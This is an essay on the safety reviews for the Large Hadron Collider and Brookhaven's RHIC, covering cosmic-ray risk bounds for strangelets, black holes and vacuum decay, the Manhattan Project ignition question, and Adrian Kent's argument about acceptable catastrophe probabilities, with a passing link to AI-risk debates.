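# The Large Hadron Collider Safety Review and What It Teaches About AI Risk

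## What was feared, and how a tiny probability is weighed against a total loss

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator near Geneva. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built it to collide beams of protons, and sometimes lead nuclei, head-on at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started in September 2008, critics asked whether a collision might produce something that would destroy the Earth. CERN had by then commissioned two safety reviews, and the physicists who wrote them found no danger. Some critics doubted the physics. Others asked how improbable a disaster that would destroy everything must be before anyone goes ahead, and whether a scientific argument can establish a probability that small. The same questions now come up in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where some writers cite the collider as a precedent.

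### Collider energies and cosmic rays

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and steers them into each other. The important quantity is the centre-of-mass energy, which is the energy of a collision that is available to make new particles. Physicists state it in electronvolts (eV); a GeV is a billion electronvolts and a TeV is a trillion. When two protons of 7 TeV each meet head-on, their momenta cancel and the full 14 TeV is available. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's second safety report, compares this to the energy of two colliding mosquitoes. Any exotic effect would have to come from the concentration of that energy in a minute volume. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), a study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States, points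 out that a batter who hits a fastball releases far more energy in total, though that energy is spread over a much larger volume.

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that arrive from space and strike the atmosphere, or the bare surface of the Moon. Here only one of the two particles is moving, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The square of the centre-of-mass energy equals the square of the total energy minus the square of the total momentum, with mass and momentum both expressed in units of energy. For a proton of energy E that hits a proton of mass m at rest, this comes to 2mE + 2m². At high energies the second term is negligible, which leaves

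E_cm ≈ √(2mE).

To match an LHC collision at E_cm = 14,000 GeV, a cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of E = (14,000)² / (2 × 0.938), where 0.938 GeV is the proton mass. That is about 10^8 GeV, or 10^17 eV, some 15,000 times the energy of a single LHC proton. The most energetic cosmic rays on record reach around 10^20 eV, and the same formula puts their collisions at about 430 TeV, thirty times the LHC's energy. The cosmic-ray argument starts from the fact that collisions at least as energetic as the collider's have gone on for billions of years, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still there.

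Cosmic-ray collisions and LHC collisions differ in how fast their products can move. Whatever a cosmic ray produces keeps the forward momentum of the incoming particle. An object with a mass of 14 TeV would carry about 7,500 times its rest energy and move at nearly the speed of light. It would cross the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second, and if it interacted only weakly with matter, it would leave on the far side. At the LHC, the momenta of the beams cancel, so a heavy product can come out slowly, perhaps slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

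The LHC's collisions are between the quarks and gluons inside the protons, which carry unequal shares of the momentum, so even "slow" black holes would usually be moving. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, calculated that most would still move much faster than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 km per second. Allowing for some braking in the rock, they found that the Earth would trap between about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 700 of them, depending on their mass and the number of dimensions of space. The Earth could therefore still trap one over the life of the machine, at least for the lighter masses. This means that the Earth's survival under cosmic rays is not enough by itself to show that slow products are safe.

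### The three mechanisms

One fear was vacuum decay. Physicists treat empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or solid. If the present state is not the one with the lowest energy, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower state, creating a bubble that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter as we know it. The LHC could cause this only if a lower state existed, a 14 TeV collision were enough to reach it, and all the more energetic collisions in space had failed to do so. Jaffe and colleagues saw nothing in the known laws of physics that requires a lower state, but they admitted that theory alone could hardly give a firm limit, since physicists understood the forces at higher energies much less completely. The cosmic-ray argument applies directly here, because a bubble would be just as fatal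 if the collision products were moving fast.

A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, a hypothetical material made of roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. Ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. Strange quarks are heavier, and the known particles that contain them decay within about a nanosecond, but some theorists have speculated that strange matter might be more stable than an ordinary nucleus. Nuclei would not turn into strange matter on their own, because many quarks would have to change at once. Whether a strangelet is dangerous depends on its electric charge. Equal numbers of the three quarks would make it neutral, but because strange quarks are heavier, there should be somewhat fewer of them, which leaves a positive charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and stay as it is, while a negative one would attract them and might convert them one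 after another until the whole Earth had become strange matter.

For that to happen, according to Jaffe and colleagues, strange matter must be stable in bulk without external pressure, very small lumps of it must at least be long-lived, a collision of heavy nuclei must be able to produce one, and its stable form must be negatively charged. They thought each of these unlikely. For instance, surface effects should make small lumps less stable, and a collision could produce only small ones. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, adds that the strangelet must then survive the impacts that bring it to rest and fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. He accepts that the theoretical case against a stable, negative, producible strangelet is generally regarded as convincing, but notes that if that case failed, the last two steps would be plausible too. One should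 therefore not multiply small probabilities for all these steps as if the steps were independent.

One fear was that the LHC would create microscopic black holes. Under Einstein's general relativity, two protons at LHC energies cannot form one, because the gravity between them is far too weak. The fear depends on space having extra dimensions beyond the familiar three, too small for anyone to have noticed. In theories of this kind, gravity spreads into all the dimensions at short range, so its pull rises more steeply as two particles approach. Giddings and Mangano write the force as proportional to 1/r^(D−2), where r is the distance between the particles and D is the number of dimensions of space and time together. This gives Newton's inverse-square law when D = 4 and an inverse eighth power when D = 10. In the simplest versions of these theories, for gravity to become strong at about 1 TeV,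 the extra dimensions would have to measure about half a millimetre if D = 6, and about 5 × 10^-13 cm if D = 11.

Even then the black hole should disappear almost at once. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking concluded that pairs of particles must form near the edge of any black hole. One particle of a pair can fall in while the other escapes, and the black hole steadily loses mass. This process is called Hawking radiation, and its natural time scale for a black hole of a few TeV is around 10^-27 seconds. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that no experiment had yet been sensitive enough to find direct evidence of it, and critics focused on this. A second argument does not depend on Hawking's result. If quarks and gluons can combine into a black hole, quantum mechanics also allows the black hole to turn back into quarks and gluons.

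For the LHC to make a dangerous black hole, extra dimensions of the right kind would have to exist, and both arguments for rapid decay would have to fail. The black hole would also have to be electrically neutral, because many charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago, and both have survived. It would have to move slowly enough for the Earth to capture it, and then swallow matter fast enough to do harm within the planet's natural lifetime.

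### The danger threshold

Let p be the probability that running the machine destroys the Earth. Someone who has to decide can go wrong in two ways. Stopping a harmless machine forfeits the knowledge it would have brought; call that loss B. Running a dangerous one forfeits everything; call that L. Since stopping costs something only if the machine was harmless, its expected loss is (1 − p)B. The expected loss from running is pL. Running is the better choice when

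pL < (1 − p)B, that is, when p < B/(B + L).

The quantity on the right is the danger threshold. If L is far larger than B, it is practically the same as B/L.

Medicine has long had this rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, state that a physician who does not know whether a patient is ill should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. This becomes the formula above if "treat" means "stop the machine", L replaces B, and the lost knowledge replaces H. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of running more tests before deciding. Kent thought Brookhaven had had a similar option, which was to do more theoretical work and perhaps a cautious series of trial experiments before the full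 programme. The analogy is limited because a physician can check the probability of a disease against earlier patients, whereas the probability of a collider disaster has to come from physical reasoning.

To put in numbers, both losses need a common unit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, take 6.5 billion deaths as the least that the destruction of the Earth would amount to. B is harder to fix. One can ask how many certain deaths people would tolerate as the price of a physics experiment, and Kent guessed that most would name a figure below ten or so. With B at ten lives,

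10 / (10 + 6.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^-9,

or about one chance in 650 million. At that probability the expected deaths, meaning the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill, come to ten.

The threshold is inversely proportional to L. The last row of the table uses Kent's rough count of future lives, which assumes that the Earth supports a population of 10^10 for a billion years and that each person lives a century.

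| Lives counted in L | Threshold if B = 10 lives | Threshold if B = 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a severe local accident) | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 6.5 × 10^9 (people alive in 2008) | 1.5 × 10^-9 | 1.5 × 10^-7 |
| 10^17 (future generations included) | 10^-16 | 10^-14 |

If one person values the experiment a hundred times more than another does, their threshold will be a hundred times higher. Counting future generations lowers the threshold by a factor of about 15 million. Ord and colleagues say that the loss of those generations may well be the greatest loss of all, but they leave both it and the loss of the rest of life on Earth out of their figure. The threshold of 1.5 × 10^-9 is therefore lenient for anyone who thinks these count. Not everyone does, and Kent suggests that people can test their own view by asking whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost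 everyone did, on a planet that remained fit for life. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so a "yes" must rest largely on concern for the people who would come later.

A longer horizon can also raise B, because the research might lead to a discovery that saves or enables a great many future lives, as Kent grants. But the derivation above treats a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths as exactly as bad as one certain death, and anyone who is risk-averse enough to think it worse will want a lower threshold.

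### Bounds and estimates

The formula requires a value of p, but the empirical part of the collider reviews supplies only an upper limit on it, called a risk bound. Suppose N collisions like those in the machine have taken place in space without a disaster, and the machine will add n more. If each had a chance q of causing a disaster, we would expect about qN disasters so far. Since there have been none, q is unlikely to be much above 1/N, and the risk from the machine is unlikely to be much above n/N. This assumes that survivors can read the record without bias. Jaffe and colleagues applied this reasoning to vacuum decay at Brookhaven. With about 10^47 comparable collisions of iron nuclei in the observable past and 2 × 10^11 collisions planned, they obtained a bound of 2 × 10^-36.

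That figure, 2 × 10^-36, is an upper bound on the chance that the machine will end the world. The true probability may be zero, and it is zero if the accepted theories are right. A risk estimate, by contrast, is a figure for how probable the event actually is. Both critics and defenders can go wrong by confusing the two. A critic who multiplies a bound by the world's population and calls the result the expected death toll has overstated what anyone knows, because the result is only an upper limit on that toll. Defenders make a mistake when they call a bound reassuring because it looks small, without comparing it with the threshold.

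Kent proposes treating the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe as if it were the true value and asking whether one would still go ahead. If so, the bound is sufficient without any other argument. Otherwise, the case for safety must also rest on theory, though the experiment may still be perfectly safe. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory and declined to say what upper limit on the probability would be acceptable. The bounds for strangelets and black holes depend on assumptions about how these objects form, move and decay, so each holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The bounds do not include the chance that this reasoning is unsound, which is called argument failure.

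## Reviews before the LHC, from the atomic bomb to Brookhaven's collider, 1942–2000

### Igniting the atmosphere

As far as Kent could establish, it was during the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, that physicists first seriously examined whether their own work might end life on Earth. They worried that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, or hydrogen nuclei in the sea. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, which might spread around the planet. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, had considered this by 1942. Hans Bethe, who headed the laboratory's theoretical division, recalled in 1991 that the calculations had shown this to be "incredibly impossible". Before the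 first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets from colleagues on whether it would wipe out all life.

In 1946 Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, three physicists on the project, set out the argument in a Los Alamos report. A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The energy comes from nitrogen fusion and is lost mainly as radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that any two nuclei that touched would react and that every reaction would release 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts).

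Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and near 10 MeV, about a hundred billion degrees, the losses were only around twice the gains. The three physicists found this disquieting. However, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, since the fusion products would escape from a smaller one before giving up their energy. No bomb then under consideration could do so. In a large fireball, Compton scattering would add to the losses, as the outgoing radiation collided with fast electrons and carried off some of their energy.

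Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still saw a "distant probability" that the burning might take a less simple form than the one they had modelled. They thought further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They had calculated a ratio of energy lost to energy gained rather than a probability, and Kent found nothing in their report from which anyone could derive one.

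The best-known number comes instead from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. In the passage, which Inside Science reproduces, Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chances that the explosion would vaporise the Earth had proved to be more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation had shown them to be "slightly less". In Buck's paraphrase, then, three in a million is the limit Compton set, and the calculated result is given only as a little below it. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, presented three in a million as a calculated probability when he revived the fear in 1975. The figure is also easy to misquote as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller. Some writers on AI have since named a "Compton constant" after it.

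Kent thinks Compton did say this, because Compton never publicly corrected Buck, although the statement reflected badly on him if it was wrong. The statement fits poorly with another remark in the same article, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Three in a million is less strange than it looks as a danger threshold for a wartime weapon. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a benefit worth about 7,000 lives would balance a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, if future generations are not counted.

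The figure has no support in physics. Bethe answered Dudley in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent asked him about the number through an intermediary in April 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe was somewhat more certain than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had been in writing. They had shown that the kind of burning they could model would die out, but neither they nor Compton had calculated how likely it was that their model had missed something.

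### Vacuum decay and the past light cone

In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle collider could set off vacuum decay. They had no theory of the vacuum good enough to settle the question, so they looked at what cosmic rays had already done. As Jaffe and colleagues present the argument, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would spread at nearly the speed of light. If a collision had started one in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light has had time to reach us, the bubble would have reached us too, and we would not be here. Therefore, no collision in that region has ever started one.

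Hut and Rees then estimated how many collisions have occurred. When two cosmic rays collide head-on in space, nearly all of their energy is available, just as in a collider. For two protons of 10^20 eV each, the centre-of-mass energy is 2 × 10^8 TeV, more than ten million times that of the LHC. Such collisions are extremely rare, but the past light cone covers the observable universe over its whole history. Hut and Rees concluded that proton collisions above 10^8 TeV had happened often enough that even collisions at those energies could be considered safe.

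They did not know whether single protons or whole nuclei would be better at disturbing the vacuum, so they estimated the number of collisions between heavy nuclei as well. In the form that Jaffe and colleagues updated, the estimate is

N ≈ 10^47 × (a/a_Fe)² × (56/A)^2.7 × (100 GeV/E)^3.4.

Here A is the mass number of the nucleus (56 for iron), a/a_Fe is its abundance in cosmic rays relative to iron, and E is the energy per nucleon (proton or neutron). The abundance is squared because both colliding nuclei must be of the rare kind. The last exponent is 3.4 because the number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls roughly as that energy to the power 1.7, and both nuclei must exceed that energy.

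Dividing the number of planned collisions by N gives the risk bound. For iron at the energy of the Brookhaven collider, this is the 2 × 10^-36 quoted earlier. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron. The bound depends on the square of the abundance, so it is weaker by a factor of 10^10, and Jaffe and colleagues arrive at 2 × 10^-26. They seem to have left out the formula's mass term here, which would weaken the bound by a further factor of about thirty, but this makes no practical difference when the bound is so small.

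This argument relies on very little physics, because a bubble would not have to survive an impact or absorb matter to grow. The counts rest on an extrapolation, because nobody had measured the abundance of nuclei heavier than iron at these energies, but they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion. A less obvious weakness is the observer selection effect. If a bubble had already reached us, nobody would be here to do the counting, so our survival may be weaker evidence than it seems.

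### From black holes to strangelets

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner under the heading "Black Holes at Brookhaven?". Wagner worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start, might create a black hole. RHIC would collide gold nuclei at 100 GeV per nucleon in each beam. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who wrote the magazine's reply, dismissed black holes but brought up strangelets, and compared them to "ice-9", a substance from science fiction that would freeze an ocean on contact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, suspected that this comment had triggered the alarm that followed. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* in London ran an article headed "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

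John Marburger, the director of Brookhaven, asked four physicists to review the disaster scenarios: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. They dealt with black holes quickly, using the quantity 2GM/(Rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, and M is a mass squeezed into a region of size R. An object becomes a black hole when this quantity reaches 1. For a RHIC collision, they assumed that 10^4 GeV of energy would be concentrated within 10^-15 cm, and they reported a result of 10^-22. Those inputs actually give about 3 × 10^-33, so the published figure overstates the effect of gravity by more than ten orders of magnitude. The error is on the cautious side, and either number rules out a black hole under ordinary gravity. The estimate does not consider extra dimensions, which later made black holes the chief worry at the LHC.

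Jaffe and colleagues took strangelets more seriously. They accepted that if a long-lived, negatively charged strangelet could exist and the collider could make one, it "might indeed be dangerous", and they knew of nothing that would stop its growth. A nearby nucleus would capture and merge with it, making a larger strangelet with a positive charge. This would absorb electrons until it was negative again and could attract the next nucleus. Later the strangelet would surround itself with positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons. These would annihilate the electrons of any atom it touched, and the strangelet would absorb the bare nucleus.

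### The Moon's survival

The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, and its surface is rich in iron. Over five billion years, about 10^28 cosmic-ray iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei there with at least 10 GeV per nucleon. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in a ten-year run. If collisions like these made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, a strangelet should have turned the Moon into strange matter long ago.

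Speed complicates the comparison. A strangelet made on the Moon usually starts out fast, and it may break up against other nuclei before it comes to rest. For a strangelet with mass number 20 and charge −1, Jaffe and colleagues calculated the chance of stopping intact as

P = exp[−350(γ − 1)], with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where v is its initial speed relative to the lunar soil. At a tenth of the speed of light, this is about one chance in six. At a fifth it is less than one in a thousand. Strangelets from RHIC would more often start out slowly. The committee therefore had to assume how the production of strangelets varies with speed, and after trying several versions it reduced the lunar count by a factor of a million. This was slightly more pessimistic than the worst case it had found.

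For iron on iron, the 10^28 collisions then count as 10^22, and the bound on the probability of disaster over ten years is

2 × 10^11 / 10^22 = 2 × 10^-11.

The result depends heavily on which lunar collisions one accepts as comparable to gold-on-gold collisions at RHIC. In the table, "gold" covers all nuclei with more than 70 protons. The AGS is an older Brookhaven accelerator that fired its beam at a fixed target.

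| Lunar collisions taken as equivalent to RHIC's | Effective number | Bound for a ten-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at AGS energy | 10^22 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC energy | 2 × 10^16 | 10^-5 |
| "Gold" on iron, at AGS energy | 10^17 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| "Gold" on iron, at RHIC energy | 2 × 10^11 | none |

The strongest bound depends on iron being as good as gold at making strangelets and on the lower energy being at least as dangerous as the higher one. A collision on the Moon needs 20 TeV per nucleon to match RHIC, and cosmic rays that energetic are several hundred thousand times rarer than those above 10 GeV. The bound of 10^-5 does not depend on the assumption about energy but still relies on iron. The bound of 2 × 10^-6 uses a heavy projectile, but not a heavy target, and keeps the lower energy. Requiring both a heavy projectile and the full energy leaves no bound.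 Jaffe and colleagues favoured the strongest bound because theory suggested that strangelets would form more readily at the lower energy.

Kent (2000) played devil's advocate against this reasoning in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets, every row of the table fails, however the strangelets' speeds are distributed. The Moon has too little gold for its survival to be evidence about collisions between gold nuclei. The calculation of how many strangelets stop intact also assumes that they break up equally easily at all energies. None of these loopholes is likely. But anyone who claims a bound of 2 × 10^-6 has to show that the chance of each assumption being wrong is about that small, and the committee had not argued that it was.

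The numbers are also less firm than the word "bound" suggests. In a 2015 note, Kent points out that they correspond to an expected total of one surviving dangerous strangelet over the Moon's history, which would still have left the Moon a 37% chance (1/e) of escaping destruction. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times weaker.

### The supernova rate

Dar and colleagues saw a larger gap in the lunar argument. If strangelets emerged only at low speeds relative to the centre of mass of the two colliding nuclei, those made at RHIC would be nearly at rest in the laboratory and could settle in the surrounding material. On the Moon, they would all be moving at close to the speed of light, and practically none would survive. Theorists expected strangelets to come mainly from the fast-moving fragments of the nuclei, but the low-speed case was the worst case. It would also explain why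 earlier experiments with heavy nuclei on fixed targets had done no harm.

For a natural equivalent, they looked to pairs of cosmic rays that meet head-on in space with nearly equal energies. They counted only very heavy nuclei, such as lead, at or above RHIC's energy, and only collisions whose centre of mass moved at less than a tenth of the speed of light. Let q be the probability that one such collision makes a slow strangelet. Over the ten billion years or so that galaxies have existed, these collisions would have left about 10^-41 q strangelets in every cubic centimetre of interstellar space. Drag from the thin gas would have brought them to rest within about five million years. A star like the Sun forms from the gas in about 10^57 cubic centimetres, so it would contain on average

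10^57 × 10^-41 q = 10^16 q

strangelets. One is enough to consume a star, which would release about a hundred times the visible and kinetic energy of a supernova. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10^10 stars, and spread over ten billion years, this makes 2.5 × 10^16 q destroyed stars a year.

Astronomers observe about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. Dar and colleagues argued that astronomers could not have overlooked a new kind of explosion that happened half as often. The rate at which stars are destroyed must therefore be below 2.5 × 10^-3 per galaxy per year, which means that q is less than 10^-19. Multiplying this by the 2 × 10^11 collisions planned at RHIC gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^-8 over ten years.

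A strangelet might also consume a star too slowly to cause an explosion, though the converted stars should still add to the light of their galaxy. If the time needed grows with the cube root of the mass, a star takes roughly a hundred times longer to consume than the Earth. A strangelet could then destroy the Earth before the aging Sun engulfs it, while stars being consumed in the same way would hardly be noticeable. For this slow destruction, the bound weakens by a factor of a hundred, to 2 × 10^-6.

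The worst-case assumptions here are also pessimistic. Jaffe and colleagues thought that with iron in place of gold and the lower AGS energy, the bound would be nearer 10^-21. But the method is much weaker at higher energies, because suitable cosmic rays are much rarer. For lead collisions at the LHC, Dar and colleagues calculated a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller, which would put the equivalent ten-year bound near one in a thousand. They advised improving the limits or relying more on theory before those experiments began.

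The argument also works only if strangelets made in space survive until a star forms around them, which could take millions of years. To be dangerous, one made at RHIC would have to last only until it reached solid matter and began to grow. Kent noted that strangelets with a lifetime between about a millionth of a second and a million years could threaten the Earth without leaving any trace among the stars. He added that repeated encounters with hydrogen might turn strangelets in space into something harmless, or that the recoil from their decays might speed them up until they broke apart.

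The lunar bound does not have this problem, because a short-lived strangelet on the Moon would have as much time to react as one at RHIC. But it fails if all strangelets are produced at low speed relative to the centre of mass. Neither bound holds if strangelets are both slow in this sense and short-lived. In their revised paper, Jaffe and colleagues called the distribution of speeds that defeats the lunar bound "bizarre", and the short life that defeats the supernova bound less unphysical but still highly contrived. But they conceded that a worst-case analysis leaves "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

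Kent also found one case in which a positively charged strangelet might be dangerous. Electric repulsion normally keeps it away from nuclei, but inside the Sun, gravity would overcome that repulsion. A strangelet would get there only if someone sent contaminated material, perhaps in a spacecraft built with reused detector parts. Kent judged the risk to be small but wanted any such material handled carefully.

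### The "comfortable margin of error"

The committee's first report, from October 1999, was more confident. The committee estimated how many dangerous strangelets would have been produced on the Moon if RHIC were to produce one: about 10,000 for iron at RHIC energy and about 50,000 for "gold" at AGS energy. It wrote that both figures left "a comfortable margin of error" and described the supernova limit as a factor of 10^8 below "the value required for the safety of RHIC".

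Kent objected that these comparisons use the wrong baseline. They measure from one dangerous strangelet at RHIC, which would be enough to destroy the Earth, so a result 10,000 times lower still allows a risk of about 1 in 10,000. To show a comfortable margin, the committee would have had to measure from a probability that people are willing to accept, and it had not named one. In the first version, the three lunar bounds were also ten times weaker than in the table above, at 2 × 10^-10, 10^-4 and 2 × 10^-5.

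Kent later guessed at how the mistake had come about. If x is the number of dangerous strangelets one expects from RHIC, the iron comparison gives the Moon a chance of survival of

exp(−10,000x).

For x = 1, this chance is so close to zero that the Moon's existence rules out near-certain destruction. But because x appears in the exponent, the chance rises to 37% for x = 1/10,000, so the Moon's existence is only weak evidence against a risk that small.

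Dar and colleagues made a related error when they concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their bound allows one expected catastrophe in that time. Kent told them this in January 2000, and pointed out that the bound is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point during such a run. The same is true of the five million years they gave for slow destruction.

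Meanwhile, Marburger had used the bounds to reassure the public in a statement on the committee's report, as had Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson in a *Nature* commentary, *Taking serious risks seriously*. Glashow and Wilson did not want to depend on theory alone: "The word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough". They therefore relied on evidence from nature and, according to Kent, considered the bounds adequate. Their demand for more than theory was reasonable, but the evidence could not meet it, because each bound depended on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and behave.

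After Kent's criticisms, the committee revised its paper. It removed the reassuring remarks, tightened the lunar calculation by a factor of ten, and based its case for safety on theory. Part of that case is that strange matter is unlikely to have a negative charge. Gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, produce a repulsion between quarks that is weaker when strange quarks are involved. If the repulsion is strong enough, strange quarks become the majority, which makes the charge negative. But a repulsion that strong also tends to push the whole lump apart, so negative strange matter would need an implausibly strong tendency to hold together.

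Jaffe and colleagues had further reasons to doubt that RHIC could make a dangerous strangelet. Calculations strongly suggested that the smallest lumps, up to the mass of six nucleons, are completely unstable. In rough models of lumps up to the mass of about 100 nucleons, some might exist for a time, but none would last long enough to be dangerous. Searches at the AGS and CERN had found no strangelets. The committee admitted that it could not reliably calculate whether strange matter is stable in bulk. It considered stability unlikely but not impossible, so it needed several arguments.

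Kent thought relying on theory in this way might be defensible, but Brookhaven had originally made a different case to the public. He believed the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first report. RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new authorisation based on the revised assessment, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

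## How small the probability must be, the dispute of 2000–2005

Kent posted the first version of *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* in September 2000, shortly after RHIC began running. He set aside the theoretical case against strangelets and asked whether the bounds on risk from the Moon and supernovae were enough on their own, as both groups of reviewers had at first suggested. He needed a limit on acceptable risk to compare them with, and as far as he knew, nobody had seriously tried to set one.

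### Kent's limits

About 6 × 10^9 people were alive at the time. The main supernova bound of Dar and colleagues therefore allows up to

2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120

expected deaths over RHIC's ten-year run. The weakest lunar bound that Jaffe and colleagues derived allows up to

10^-5 × 6 × 10^9 = 60,000.

Both results are only upper bounds, but Kent was sure that RHIC would never have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

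He needed two premises from risk analysis to treat a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. The first is risk aversion, which means valuing a gamble at no more than the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. People who buy insurance are risk-averse in this sense, since they pay more than they can expect to get back. The second premise is that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. This is easier to doubt, because some people may feel that each further death adds less once the total is in the billions. They will consider a risk at the bound less bad than 120 certain deaths.

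For an individual, a risk of 2 × 10^-8 is about the same as a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which hardly anyone worries about. But the collider exposes six billion people to the risk together, and a disaster would kill all of them.

Kent then asked when such a risk would be negligible. If one certain death is not negligible, the expected deaths must be well below one. This requires

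p ≪ 1 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^-10

for the whole run. Of the strangelet bounds, only the strongest lunar one, 2 × 10^-11, is below this figure. It still allows 0.12 expected deaths, which is as bad as a one-in-eight chance of killing one person.

To find out what regulators accept elsewhere, he turned to the rules of the UK National Radiological Protection Board for solid nuclear waste. A disposal site had to keep the risk of serious harm to health below 10^-5 a year, and its operators had to go on reducing the risk until it was below 10^-6. These figures applied to the "critical group", the people whose habits or location exposed them most, who usually numbered between a few and a few hundred. Kent took a typical accident to kill about five people. Spreading the same expected loss over the world's population gives

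10^-6 × 5 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15 a year.

This step assumes that the regulator cares about the total number of deaths. But the rule, as Kent describes it, could instead limit the risk to each exposed person. The supernova bound of 2 × 10^-9 a year would then be 500 times smaller than the limit. Kent's scaling seems reasonable, since most people would want stricter limits for a plant that endangered a city than for one that endangered a farm, but he cites no rule that requires it.

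His lowest limit includes future generations, which he put at 10^17 lives, ten million times his round figure for the present population. Dividing by that factor gives

10^-15 / 10^7 = 10^-22 a year.

One premise is that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth. Another is that future lives count as much as present ones. For this, Kent could point to the radiation board, which held that people living at any time in the future deserve at least the protection given to those alive now. But the board had in mind people who will exist and might suffer from buried waste. Counting people who would never be born as a loss is a further step, and Kent conceded that it is hard to say who would bear that loss.

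In the note he added in July 2015, Kent also corrected one of his figures. Earlier versions of his paper, including the one published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004, had doubled the weakest Brookhaven bound, which would make the expected deaths 120,000 instead of 60,000. He also marked the bounds as approximate, because the reviewers had rounded them and had not chosen a confidence level. Neither change affects his limits. Kent seems to have made a mistake in the note itself. He wrote that nobody could derive a bound stronger than 1/e times the stated one, and put this at 1 in 36,788 for the most conservative case, but it should be about 1 in 27,000 if the stated bound is 10^-4, or about 1 in 270,000 if it is 10^-5.

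### Objections and replies

Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel and was one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* in October 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent did not argue the point, but cited the remark as a warning to anyone inclined to trust the risk analysis of scientists whom an institution had picked to defend its experiments. De Rújula would have been right to object if Kent had presented 120 as the expected number of deaths, but Kent used it only as an upper limit.

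Critics also complained that Kent weighed the risk of the research but ignored its benefits. He thought this partly fair. It does not affect the argument about 120 deaths, because people who would refuse to let an experiment kill 120 bystanders have already taken its benefits into account. The chance of a life-saving discovery might show that a limit of 10^-15 a year is too strict, though research could also lead to unforeseen harm. He added that benefits may justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and the public had heard that this risk was negligible.

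Some people feared that limits like these would end collider experiments and much else. Kent accepted that they might delay or rule out some interesting experiments, but saw no reason why every such experiment had to go ahead. He noted that regulators already used limits of 10^-6 quite widely, and he thought it possible to reduce the risk from a specific mechanism to many orders of magnitude below that. He accepted that people would have to revise a policy that proved impossible to apply consistently, but he wanted to see actual examples first. This is the weakest of his answers because, although he believed that further research could have tightened RHIC's bounds "very significantly", he did not show that it could have brought them anywhere near 10^-15.

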